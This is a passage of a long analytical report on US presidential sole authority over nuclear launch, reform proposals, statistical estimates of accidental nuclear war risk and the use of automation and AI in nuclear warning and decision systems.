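Resignation is weaker still, because it removes the person who objects but leaves the order for a deputy to carry out. A senior resignation might delay an unprovoked strike and alert Congress, but it would achieve little in the ten minutes after a warning.

Wellerstein asks why, if people count on officers to veto a mad order, the government does not make that veto official. An informal veto either lets unelected soldiers overrule the president on an undefined set of questions or, if officers would not use it, leaves the public relying on a safeguard that does not exist.

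### Schlesinger and Milley

James Schlesinger's instruction in 1974 is the most famous precedent for resisting a president's nuclear order, but it is less certain than most accounts suggest. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, gives two versions in Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*. In one, Schlesinger told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to check with him before carrying out any military order from Nixon. In the other, he told commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order.

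Goldsmith adds that the historical record is still disputed. The difference between the two versions matters because the first covers any use of troops, while only the second is specifically about a nuclear launch.

The evidence is better for what General Mark Milley did around the end of Donald Trump's first term. Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was worried about Trump's behaviour, especially after a crowd of Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. He assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack. He also told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order.

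Milley later defended these actions to Congress. In a September 2021 memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command". His role in a decision conference was to help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". On this account, he was reminding officers of the normal procedure, not claiming a veto.

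That defence is fair, since the chairman does belong in the conference, but a reminder to include him could at most have delayed an order. Knight-Boyle notes that the officers had no duty to obey Schlesinger or Milley over the president, and that both men might have been unable to stop a launch even after hearing of it. In both episodes, senior officials doubted the existing safeguards enough to improvise their own.

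### The war with Iran

In January 2026, the New York Times asked President Trump whether there were any limits on his global powers. He answered, "My own morality. My own mind. It's the only thing that can stop me." On February 28, the United States began a campaign of strikes against Iran. In March, Goldsmith wrote that he feared Trump's morality and mind were also the only constraints on his use of nuclear weapons there.

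Goldsmith wrote that most international lawyers would consider most or all nuclear strikes in that war illegal, but he did not expect government lawyers to object. They had already approved attacks on boats that the administration linked to drug cartels, apparently accepting the White House's account of the facts. He also doubted that officers would refuse an order. The government's stated policy is to consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to defend vital interests, but that policy does not bind the president. Trump's letter to Congress about the strikes had already said they served "vital United States national interests".

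Goldsmith's last point weakens Kehler's reassurance. Kehler had said he would ask whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital interests were at stake, but in this war the president had already answered one of those questions in writing.

The debate grew in early April, when Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not meet his demands. In Human Rights Watch's *More than 200 Organizations and Experts Call for an End* (2026), the signatories wrote that this might amount to a threat of genocide. According to Axios' *Trump's Iran threats raise moral stakes for military members* (2026), Trump had dismissed questions about war crimes, telling reporters, "The war crime is allowing Iran to have a nuclear weapon."

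On April 23 Trump ruled out using a nuclear weapon against Iran, saying that nobody should ever be allowed to use one (Davenport, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*, 2026). He also said he did not need one, because conventional weapons had already "decimated" the Iranians (Al-Monitor, *Trump says US will not use nuclear weapon in Iran war*, 2026).

The worry continued in May, when Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump had many of the psychological traits that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. Klippenstein (2026) reported in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, told senators in September that the department was increasing the president's nuclear options. By November more than 200 organisations were urging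 Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Kyrylenko (2026) in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*.

There is no public evidence that Trump asked for a nuclear strike or that any officer had to consider refusing one. The war therefore did not test the checks, but it created the conditions in which their defenders expect them to be weakest. Kehler and Weaver may be right that nobody could start a nuclear war on a quiet day, but they gave their reassurances in July 2025, seven months before the strikes began, and even then Weaver did not extend his to wartime.

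Public opinion might not restrain a president much either. A 2023 poll found that 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. But Singh cites a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino about a hypothetical war with Iran, in which the alternative to a nuclear strike was a ground war with heavy American losses. A majority supported using a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city, even if it killed 100,000 civilians.

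### Who decides elsewhere

The evidence on other countries is much thinner. The table draws mainly on Wellerstein, who described these arrangements as they appeared in 2019.

| State | Who appears to give the order | Whose agreement may be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president, perhaps the defence minister or chief of the general staff | At least two of these three |
| China | The heads of two civilian committees | Both, but one person heads both |
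| Britain | The prime minister | Nobody |
| France | The president | Perhaps the president's chief military aide |
| India | The prime minister, as head of a political council | Unclear |
| Pakistan | The prime minister, as head of the National Command Authority | Unclear |

Russia's system seems to offer the strongest protection against one reckless leader. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* says it is designed to stop any one person from ordering a launch, perhaps with extra hurdles for a first strike. But outsiders do not know whether a launch requires the president's approval. If it does not, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff could order one without the president. In August 1991 the defence minister joined the plot against Gorbachev, so a rule that guards against a deranged president might also help a coup.

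China's rule is also meant to require two people, but one person can satisfy it because the head of state leads both of the committees involved. By some accounts, France's president holds half the codes and the chief of the president's military staff holds the other half. It is unclear whether that officer could refuse in practice.

Singh counts India and Pakistan among the states with more collective decision-making, while Wellerstein thinks they may work much like the United States. Both countries have councils, but a council that votes is very different from one that only advises. Britain has tried to deny its military a veto over the prime minister, because it sees such a veto as a threat to civilian control.

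Israel reportedly requires the prime minister and the defence minister to agree to a launch. If one person holds both posts, another minister takes the second role, a safeguard the Chinese system lacks. The Israeli arrangement is the clearest sign that a nuclear state can require two civilians to consent, though nobody outside the government can confirm how it would work in a war.

### Requiring someone else's consent

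Some American reformers want a second person to approve a nuclear order. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the secretary of defense certify that an order is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. In May 2025 Representative Scott Peters introduced a narrower bill under which the secretary of defense would certify a first strike to Congress.

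Knight-Boyle doubts that a presidential appointee would be much of a check. She also thinks that giving an unelected official a veto would cause constitutional trouble, and that the country might be unable to respond to an attack if the second person were dead or disagreed. Another proposal meets some of these objections by giving the second and third votes to the next two people in the presidential line of succession, usually the vice president and the speaker of the House. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2019) notes that the government already tracks these officials continuously and can reach them at a moment's notice. If it could not reach them in time, the president alone would decide.

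That fallback covers death and lost communications, but not disagreement. Disagreement is a serious problem after a real attack, but the rule is meant to allow for it before a first strike, so the case for requiring a second person's consent is much stronger then. Singh, who is wary of most reforms, considers requiring consent within the executive branch the least problematic of them.

Other reformers would give the decision on first use to Congress. The Senate rejected an early version of this proposal by 68 votes to 10 in 1972. In 2017 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed to ban a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In January 2025 they reintroduced a bill to restrict first use.

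The main objections are that Congress might deadlock and that a public debate could alert the enemy, who might then strike first. The 2017 bill would also have required a vote before a nuclear response to a devastating biological or cyber attack. Supporters can reply that a president starting a nuclear war usually has time to ask Congress. But Wellerstein suspects that supporters do not expect Congress ever to approve first use, which would make the bill a disguised ban on it.

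Whether Congress can limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons is an open constitutional question. Mulligan (2017), in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, explains that a president's power is usually weakest when it conflicts with an act of Congress. Defenders of presidential power argue that choosing weapons in a war is a battlefield decision that Congress cannot control. Courts have often avoided ruling on such disputes.

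Under the 2017 bill, a president who sincerely believed a false alarm could still have launched nuclear weapons without asking anyone. The bill restricted only first strikes, which it defined as strikes made without the president determining that an enemy had already launched a nuclear strike.

### Giving the president more time

Ending launch on warning would deal with false alarms more directly. Blair wanted to remove first use and launch on warning from the president's options, and to build a command system that could survive an attack and order retaliation later. The president would then have no reason to act on sensor data alone.

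Defenders of the option say it strengthens deterrence by making an enemy doubt that a surprise attack could succeed. Weaver adds that it matters mainly on an ordinary day, when no bombers are on alert and only some submarines are at sea. In a crisis, the United States could disperse more bombers and submarines, so losing the land-based missiles would matter less. This is a good reason to think a president could risk waiting in a crisis, when a false alarm would be most dangerous. But Knight-Boyle warns that dispersing them could alarm the other side.

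A policy against launching on warning would still leave the missiles able to fire within minutes, and a president could ignore the policy. Taking the missiles off high alert would physically delay their launch, including in a rash first strike, but would not delay a strike with submarines or other weapons that remained ready.

Weaver objects to taking missiles off alert for two reasons. Minuteman guidance systems run all the time and often fail to restart after maintenance, so commanders would not know how many missiles they could return to alert. He also expects that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whoever finished first might be tempted to attack. The guidance problem is specific to one ageing missile, and engineers could design a replacement without it. The race is harder to dismiss, but the temptation to attack would be small if each side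 still had enough submarines at sea to retaliate.

Feaver has suggested using missile defences to let a president wait while interceptors dealt with the attack. No existing system could stop a large Russian attack, and Knight-Boyle points out that Russia and China could respond by building more missiles.

Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available as long as nuclear weapons exist, which she considers an argument for eliminating them. Dumbacher is more hopeful about limits on first strikes, but notes that few members of Congress have backed them. The Congressional Research Service lists several current bills, including the Markey–Lieu and Peters bills and one that would adopt a policy of no first use. Another, H.R. 8902, would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war has not been declared. The service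 reports no vote on any of these bills, and the president still had sole authority in December 2026.

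## What the record of no accidental detonation can prove

In the 81 years since 1945, no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident, without authorization or in response to a false warning. If the chance of such a detonation is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly chance | Chance of 81 clean years | Average wait for a detonation |
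|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 years |
| 1% | 44% | 100 years |
| 3.6% | 5% | 28 years |

The record is good evidence against a yearly risk of accidental detonation above 3.6 per cent, because at that level there would have been only a one-in-twenty chance of going this long without one. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between lower figures. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Ruling out a risk of 0.1 per cent as firmly as the record rules out 3.6 per cent would take about 3,000 years without an accidental detonation.

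Counting weapons instead of years leaves the upper limit on the total yearly risk unchanged. If the world had held 30,000 warheads on average (an invented round number), the record would cover about 2.4 million warhead-years and rule out a risk much above one in 800,000 per warhead per year. Across 30,000 warheads, that adds up to nearly 4 per cent a year.

How far the record should change someone's mind also depends on how sure they were beforehand. The blogger Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, starts with someone in 1962 who estimates the yearly chance of nuclear war at 1 per cent. After 62 years without one, that person should lower the estimate to about 0.64 per cent if they had thought the true figure might be well above or below 1 per cent, but only to 0.99 per cent if they had been almost certain of it.

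### A risk that changes

The risk has certainly not been constant. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10 per cent of all the risk of nuclear war between 1955 and 2021, although it made up only 0.13 per cent of that time.

Suppose 80 quiet years each carried a 0.1 per cent risk of an accidental detonation, and one crisis year carried a 25 per cent risk. The chance of getting through all 81 years without a detonation would be about 69 per cent, so a clean record would be the likely result. But the future risk would depend mostly on how often such crisis years occur, which is hard to estimate from a record that contains only one.

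The years are not independent either. A design flaw can affect thousands of weapons at once, and an accident can prompt repairs that make later years safer. Because American warheads are now safer, an estimate based on the early decades probably overstates today's risk of an accidental detonation. It may understate other risks, since there were fewer nuclear states for most of those years. Hellman still assumes a constant risk, because nobody knows when the next dangerous period will come.

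### Counting barriers instead of years

Engineers who study rare disasters also look at partial failures. Hellman's example is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. That month a tyre hit debris and burst, which ruptured a fuel tank. The fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. The first two steps towards the crash had therefore happened repeatedly before the first fatal accident.

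For nuclear weapons, the same approach multiplies how often trouble starts by the chance that each barrier fails. In an example with invented numbers, serious false alarms start twice a decade, one in ten gets past the officers to a leader, and the leader responds to one in twenty of those with a launch. The yearly risk is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. If, during a crisis, half the alarms reached the leader and the leader launched in response to a quarter of those, the risk would be 25 times higher until the crisis ended.

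Wildeford (2022), in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, made a simple estimate of the risk. He counted ten past incidents that might have led to a nuclear exchange. He put the chance of another such incident by 2032 at 28 per cent, and the chance that any one incident escalates at 5 per cent. The product is 1.4 per cent for the decade, though Wildeford gives about 2 per cent.

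A calculation like this can include only the failures someone has thought of. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) compares the claim that a nuclear reactor fails once in a million years of operation with the record, which includes accidents within about 15,000 reactor-years. Reactors usually failed in ways nobody had anticipated.

### Three models

Hellman's first model, from 2008, covers one route to full-scale nuclear war, through a crisis like that of 1962. It multiplies four numbers:

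- a 6 per cent yearly chance of an event that could start such a crisis
- a one-in-three chance that the event does so
- a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon
- a 10 to 50 per cent chance that this use grows into full-scale war

The result is 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, which Hellman considers a lower bound because the model leaves out every other route. He compared the danger to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, assuming each plant has a one-in-a-million chance of failing per year. If each plant instead fails about once in 15,000 years, the equivalent number is 3 to 75 plants.

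The first two inputs rest on three events, and only one of these, the Cuban missile crisis, became a major crisis. Baum and colleagues object that there might have been one such event or five if history had gone slightly differently. The last two inputs are even weaker, because no crisis has gone that far.

Hellman has since argued more simply for a risk of about 1 per cent a year, with a range of a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. He thinks 10 per cent is too high because there has been no nuclear war since 1945. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low because it would mean that the world could probably go about a thousand years without a nuclear war, through some 15 crises like that of 1962.

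Whether 0.1 per cent is too low depends on how dangerous the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Kennedy put the odds of war, not necessarily nuclear war, between one in three and even. Hellman (2022) puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war above 10 per cent. With one such crisis every 66 years, Bundy's figure gives a yearly risk of about 0.015 per cent, and Kennedy's gives 0.5 to 0.8 per cent for war of any kind. Hellman's 10 per cent gives only 0.15 per cent, so a yearly risk of 1 per cent would require either a much more dangerous crisis or a lot of risk from other routes.

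Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a narrower risk, that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false indication of attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a disaster. In quiet times, a launch happens only if an alarm looks serious enough for officers to take it to the leader and the leader then decides to launch. In a crisis, even a minor alarm can reach the leader if officers cannot explain it before time runs out.

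The model's alarm rates come from American data for 1977 to 1983, when officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to evaluate possible threats, and either none or two a year at the next level. The model assumes that the chance of a crisis in any year is at most 6 per cent, and most likely 2 per cent, and that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. A computer ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges like these.

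| Assumption | Average yearly risk | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

With average inputs, the two countries would spend about 14 hours a year in crisis, but those hours would account for about half of the total risk.

The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had brought a leader to that decision, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and nobody launched. As they do for any safeguard with no known failures, they start by treating every chance of a launch from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjust for the cases on record. With one case and no launch, this gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would launch next time. That figure reflects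 the lack of data rather than any knowledge of leaders. They acknowledge that the method is better at producing a range than a best estimate.

They also had to use American alarm rates for Russia, and those rates were old because NORAD stopped releasing its figures in the mid-1980s. As a check, they compared their result with the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when the warning systems they modelled were in place and no accidental war occurred. That record could rule out only an average risk above about 8 per cent a year, so a badly wrong model could still pass the check.

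The model may be more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If an error had doubled both figures, the risk would still fall by two-thirds.

In 2018, Baum and colleagues built the broadest of the three models. Six of its 14 scenarios begin when a state in a war or crisis decides to strike first, knowing it is not under nuclear attack. The other eight begin with a false belief that a nuclear attack has happened. Four of these involve a real explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four involve a false alarm. To get the total risk, the researchers multiply how often each scenario begins by the chance that it ends in war, then add up the results.

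They assigned no probabilities, because doing so would have required "considerable guesswork". Their weakest assumption is that the scenarios can be told apart. The Cuban missile crisis fits several of them, and a crisis makes many of them more likely at the same time, so anyone who adds probabilities to the model will have to avoid counting the same danger twice.

### Two readings of a close call

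A close call can show that a barrier works, because it held, or that it is wearing out, because a problem got as far as the barrier. Barrett and colleagues' method shows why choosing between these readings is so hard.

Suppose that *n* alarms occur in *T* years and officers stop all of them. Alarms then occur at a rate of *n*/*T* a year, and under this method the average chance that the officers will miss the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of *n*/(*T*(*n* + 2)), which approaches 1/*T* as *n* grows. Over 81 years, ten alarms give a risk of about 1.0 per cent a year and a thousand give about 1.2 per cent.

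Each extra alarm is evidence that trouble starts more often, but also that the barrier is more reliable, and these two effects nearly cancel out. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the length of the clean record, and counting alarms adds very little. Barrett and colleagues found a similar effect in their model, where lowering the alarm rate reduced the risk by a smaller proportion.

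Close calls are therefore much more informative when there is separate evidence about the barrier, especially how often the same barrier has failed elsewhere and out of how many trials. The switch that stopped the Goldsboro bomb had failed on other weapons, which suggests that the barrier was weak, although nobody has published how often such switches worked. In June 1980 the sensors contradicted the false missile counts, as designers had intended, and a launch was still several steps away. Both facts suggest that the barrier held.

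Drills would provide the best evidence about a person's judgement. If Soviet commanders had shown realistic false alarms to a hundred officers in Stanislav Petrov's job without telling them it was a test, the number who reported an attack would be better evidence about the system than his one decision. Hellman's estimate for the submarine B-59 shows how little can be concluded from a single decision. He suggests that, if the reports are correct, there was around a 25 per cent chance that the submarine would have fired its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it.

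The significance of a close call also depends on what people did afterwards. It is weak evidence about the risk today if it led engineers to replace a bad part, but the warning still applies if nothing was repaired.

Some writers avoid these details by borrowing a ratio from other fields. The forum post *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* uses a figure of about 100 close calls for every disaster, and concludes that nuclear war was very likely and the world has been improbably lucky. That conclusion assumes many more close calls than anyone knows of. If each of the 60 incidents that Baum and colleagues collected had carried a 1 per cent chance of war, there would still have been a 55 per cent chance of no war.

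### Cases that stayed secret

There are probably more close calls than the known ones. Bennett says the known close calls can therefore help establish only a lower bound on the risk. Baum and colleagues expect their list to include a relatively large share of the American incidents, because the United States is fairly open and historians have studied it closely. A comment on *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* adds that the practice of releasing documents after 25 years is American, and that researchers can miss a close call even in open files.

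Secrecy mainly affects estimates of how well the barriers work. It probably does not affect the clean record, since an accidental nuclear explosion would be very hard to hide. Learning of a thousand more Russian alarms that duty officers dismissed would change the estimates little, for the reason given above, but learning of one case in which a leader ordered a launch and an officer refused would change them a great deal, because it would show that the leader's judgement had failed as a barrier.

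Secrecy can also make a system look worse than it is. Dramatic failures tend to reach the public through memoirs and journalists, while records of the thousands of times a lock, switch or duty officer worked normally stay secret. Without those records, nobody can calculate a failure rate.

### Would anyone be here to notice?

The record is also biased by survival, and would be even if every archive were open. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it, so observers always find a past without one. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that destroy observers. They wrote about asteroids and supervolcanoes, but others have applied the argument to nuclear war.

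The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He agrees that observers could not have found a fatal catastrophe in their past, but argues that their long survival is evidence that such catastrophes are rare, because survival is much more likely if they are. In his main example, someone many generations into a world with supervolcanoes estimates how often they erupt. Given that life has survived, the true rate is probably higher than the observed one. But survival also makes a low rate more likely, and the two effects cancel out, so the survivor should treat the record like a long series of coin tosses. Dynomight reaches the same conclusion about nuclear war.

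Thomas seems to be right, but for nuclear weapons the dispute matters less than it might appear. If the Goldsboro bomb had exploded, almost everyone would have survived to record it, so observer selection can hardly distort the record of accidental detonations. Even a large nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, which weakens the argument from observer selection, as a commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* notes.

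If the argument is right and a war would leave half as many observers, a yearly risk of 3.6 per cent would give about 10 per cent of observers a clean 81-year record, rather than 5 per cent. The record would still count strongly against a risk that high.

### What forecasters think

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest recent survey in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chances of several events. The table gives the median answers.

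| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental detonation by 2030 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear launch in the mistaken belief of being under attack, by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of accidental detonation is twenty times the superforecasters', and we cannot tell from the record which is right. Averaged over roughly five years, the experts' estimate is about 0.2 per cent a year and the superforecasters' about 0.01 per cent. The chance of 81 years without an accidental detonation would be about 85 per cent at the first rate and 99 per cent at the second. The experts also disagreed with each other, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01 to 10 per cent. Most respondents lived in the United States or Western Europe, so the survey has some of the same bias as the historical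 record.

Forecasters usually improve by checking their predictions against events, but this is almost impossible for nuclear war. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but if that estimate was right, there was an 80 per cent chance that none would.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives a more extreme example of disagreement. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that someone in London would be killed by a Russian nuclear weapon over the next month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest. At workshops in 2024, the Carnegie researchers found extraordinary uncertainty about whether specific crises would turn nuclear and traced it mainly to deep disagreement about how wars escalate.

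The political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, doubts that nuclear danger can be calculated. He quotes the forecaster Nate Silver's figure of about 0.35 per cent a year for large-scale nuclear war, which he says is "not unreasonably" assumed, but he thinks models of calculable risk leave out deeper uncertainty. Williams and colleagues reply that words can mislead more than numbers. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 per cent chance of success but told Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good.

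The experts and the superforecasters disagreed less about remedies than about the risk of a catastrophe, on which their estimates differed by a factor of five. The experts thought that fail-safe reviews in every nuclear state would cut that risk by 20 per cent, and the superforecasters thought 10 per cent.

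## Automation and AI in warning and decision

Computers have helped detect missile attacks since the early 1960s, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union automated part of the process of ordering retaliation. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), including the language models behind chatbots, to the work that leads up to a nuclear decision. Several governments have promised that a person will always make the decision itself. How much protection that gives depends on whether the person would notice that the machine was wrong and have time to act.

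### Automation before AI

Satellites and radars produce far more data than people could read, so computers filter it first. A program compares infrared flashes and radar echoes with what a missile should look like, discards most of them and shows officers the rest. In the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, false data bypassed this filter and reached the screens. In 1983 the filter itself failed when a Soviet computer classified what was probably sunlight as missiles, but Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning.

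Engineers wrote the rules in those older programs and could check them line by line. Many newer AI systems learn their rules from examples. This makes them better at recognising messy patterns, but even their builders often cannot explain a particular answer.

The Soviet Union went beyond warning with Perimeter, a system designed to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership. Western writers often call it Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985, and most published accounts describe its operation in five steps.

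1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether it can still reach the high command.
4. If it detects explosions and cannot reach anyone, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launch special rockets, which fly over the country and radio the firing order to the nuclear missiles.

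Accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system differ on whether it could send the launch order without a human decision. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, said that people in a bunker had to make the decision, and that the leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Some other former Soviet officials said the system could send the order without them. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) follows Yarynich's account and calls Perimeter semi-autonomous because it delegated authority to a lower-level official.

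Yarynich's account is the more detailed, but Russia has released too little for outsiders to confirm it. Even if he was right, the officers would have had little control. They would have known only that the instruments showed nuclear explosions and that nobody in Moscow was answering, and they would have been trained to fire in that situation. In practice, this was predelegation of launch authority, which an automated system activated.

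Perimeter may also have made a mistaken launch less likely. Yarynich argued that leaders who were sure of retaliation would feel less pressure to fire on a doubtful warning and could wait to see whether anything exploded. American reformers make the same argument for a command system that can survive an attack. The commander of Russia's strategic missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

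### Where AI is being used

No government has announced that an AI system may order a nuclear launch, but AI is entering the work around that decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from an American non-profit organisation, lists AI uses in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support (software that summarises a situation and suggests options). These uses could affect how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings, judge an enemy's intentions and compare their options.

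Most of the public evidence comes from conventional war. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the American military has used AI more in the war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Software from contractors such as Palantir gathered data from satellites and intercepted signals, and AI tools including Anthropic's Claude searched the data for possible targets to show commanders. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day.

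In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to speed up the military's adoption of AI. According to a memo announcing it, three million civilian and military staff are to get access to leading models, at every classification level. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, summarising a CNN report, adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards.

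All of this is hard to keep separate from nuclear decisions, because the same satellites and analysts serve conventional and nuclear commanders, and a nuclear crisis would probably grow out of a conventional one. A president deciding whether to believe a missile warning would want to know what the enemy had been doing that week, and might rely on a summary written by an AI system.

### Promises of human control

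A "human in the loop" is a person who must make or approve a decision before a system acts on it. The main public commitments to keeping a human in the loop differ in how much of the process they cover.

| Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use |
| Paper by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
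| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | Nuclear command systems that contain AI, which should not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves |

The Pentagon reaffirmed the American policy in February 2026, under a new administration. The UN resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not parties to the joint paper or the US–China statement.

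The 2022 texts are the strongest, because the word "informing" extends them to warning and intelligence. But they do not define which actions are "critical" or how much a person has to do, so an officer who only clicks "accept" on a summary is in the loop, as is one who reads the raw radar data. The US–China statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could comply with it and still automate every earlier step, from the first sensor report to the list of recommended strikes.

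None of the four texts provides a way to check compliance, and checking would be difficult. An inspector can count missile silos, but two command centres with identical screens could be running very different software. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

The promises also address the so far hypothetical danger that a machine could start a nuclear war without human involvement. In every false alarm on record, people were part of the decision process. A leader who launched because of a false warning would not be breaking the promises.

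### How AI could strengthen control

One argument for using AI in warning systems is that it could reduce the number of false alarms officers have to evaluate. In early 1980 American officers were holding more than two conferences a week to evaluate possible threats. If better software could explain nine out of ten of these alarms before anyone called a conference, officers would hold about one a month. They would be less tired and less used to dismissing warnings, and they would give each remaining warning more attention.

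AI's speed could also give the president more time to decide. A missile's flight time is fixed, so the president could use any minutes that software saves on detection and assessment. If AI cut six minutes from those steps, the president would have twelve minutes instead of the six that Ronald Reagan complained about. The gain would be smaller for a missile from a nearby submarine, which would arrive much sooner.

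Torges (2026) notes in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that machines, unlike people, do not get tired or freeze. An AI system could compare a warning with decades of earlier false alarms, or remind a frightened official that no second sensor had confirmed the warning. It could also check the warning screens against satellite and radar data, as officers did in 1979 and 1980, but it would take only seconds.

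These benefits are plausible, but there is very little public evidence of how large they would be. The main weakness is the training data. No state has ever detected a real nuclear attack, so a system could be trained on thousands of real harmless events but only on simulated attacks. It might become excellent at recognising old rocket bodies and sunlit clouds and still be unreliable on a signal unlike any in its training data. A system trained on simulated attacks might well have classified the false alarm of November 1979 as real, because that alarm came from a simulation.

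### How AI could weaken control

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a related paradox that experts have warned about for decades. As a system becomes more automated, total errors fall, but people cause a larger share of those that remain.

A more accurate warning system can increase the risk of a false alarm being believed if officers trust it too much. In an invented example, a system reports ten convincing false attacks a decade and wary officers catch 99 per cent of them, so an average of 0.1 gets through. Engineers then improve the system so that it reports only one false attack a decade, but the officers come to trust it and catch only 80 per cent. The average that gets through doubles to 0.2. Because the officers' vigilance may change with the software's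 accuracy, a test of the risk would have to measure both.

Some recent research suggests that people become less vigilant when they use AI. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots that tend to agree with users gave them false confidence. Neither finding is about missile-warning officers, who train for the job and whose procedures require confirmation, so the effect on them might be smaller.

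Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that, early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. The number of recommendations was part of the problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that someone who must approve a thousand targets in a day cannot deliberate about them. It imagines Petrov facing dozens of high-confidence alerts at once, each requiring a response, instead of one alarm that he had time to doubt.

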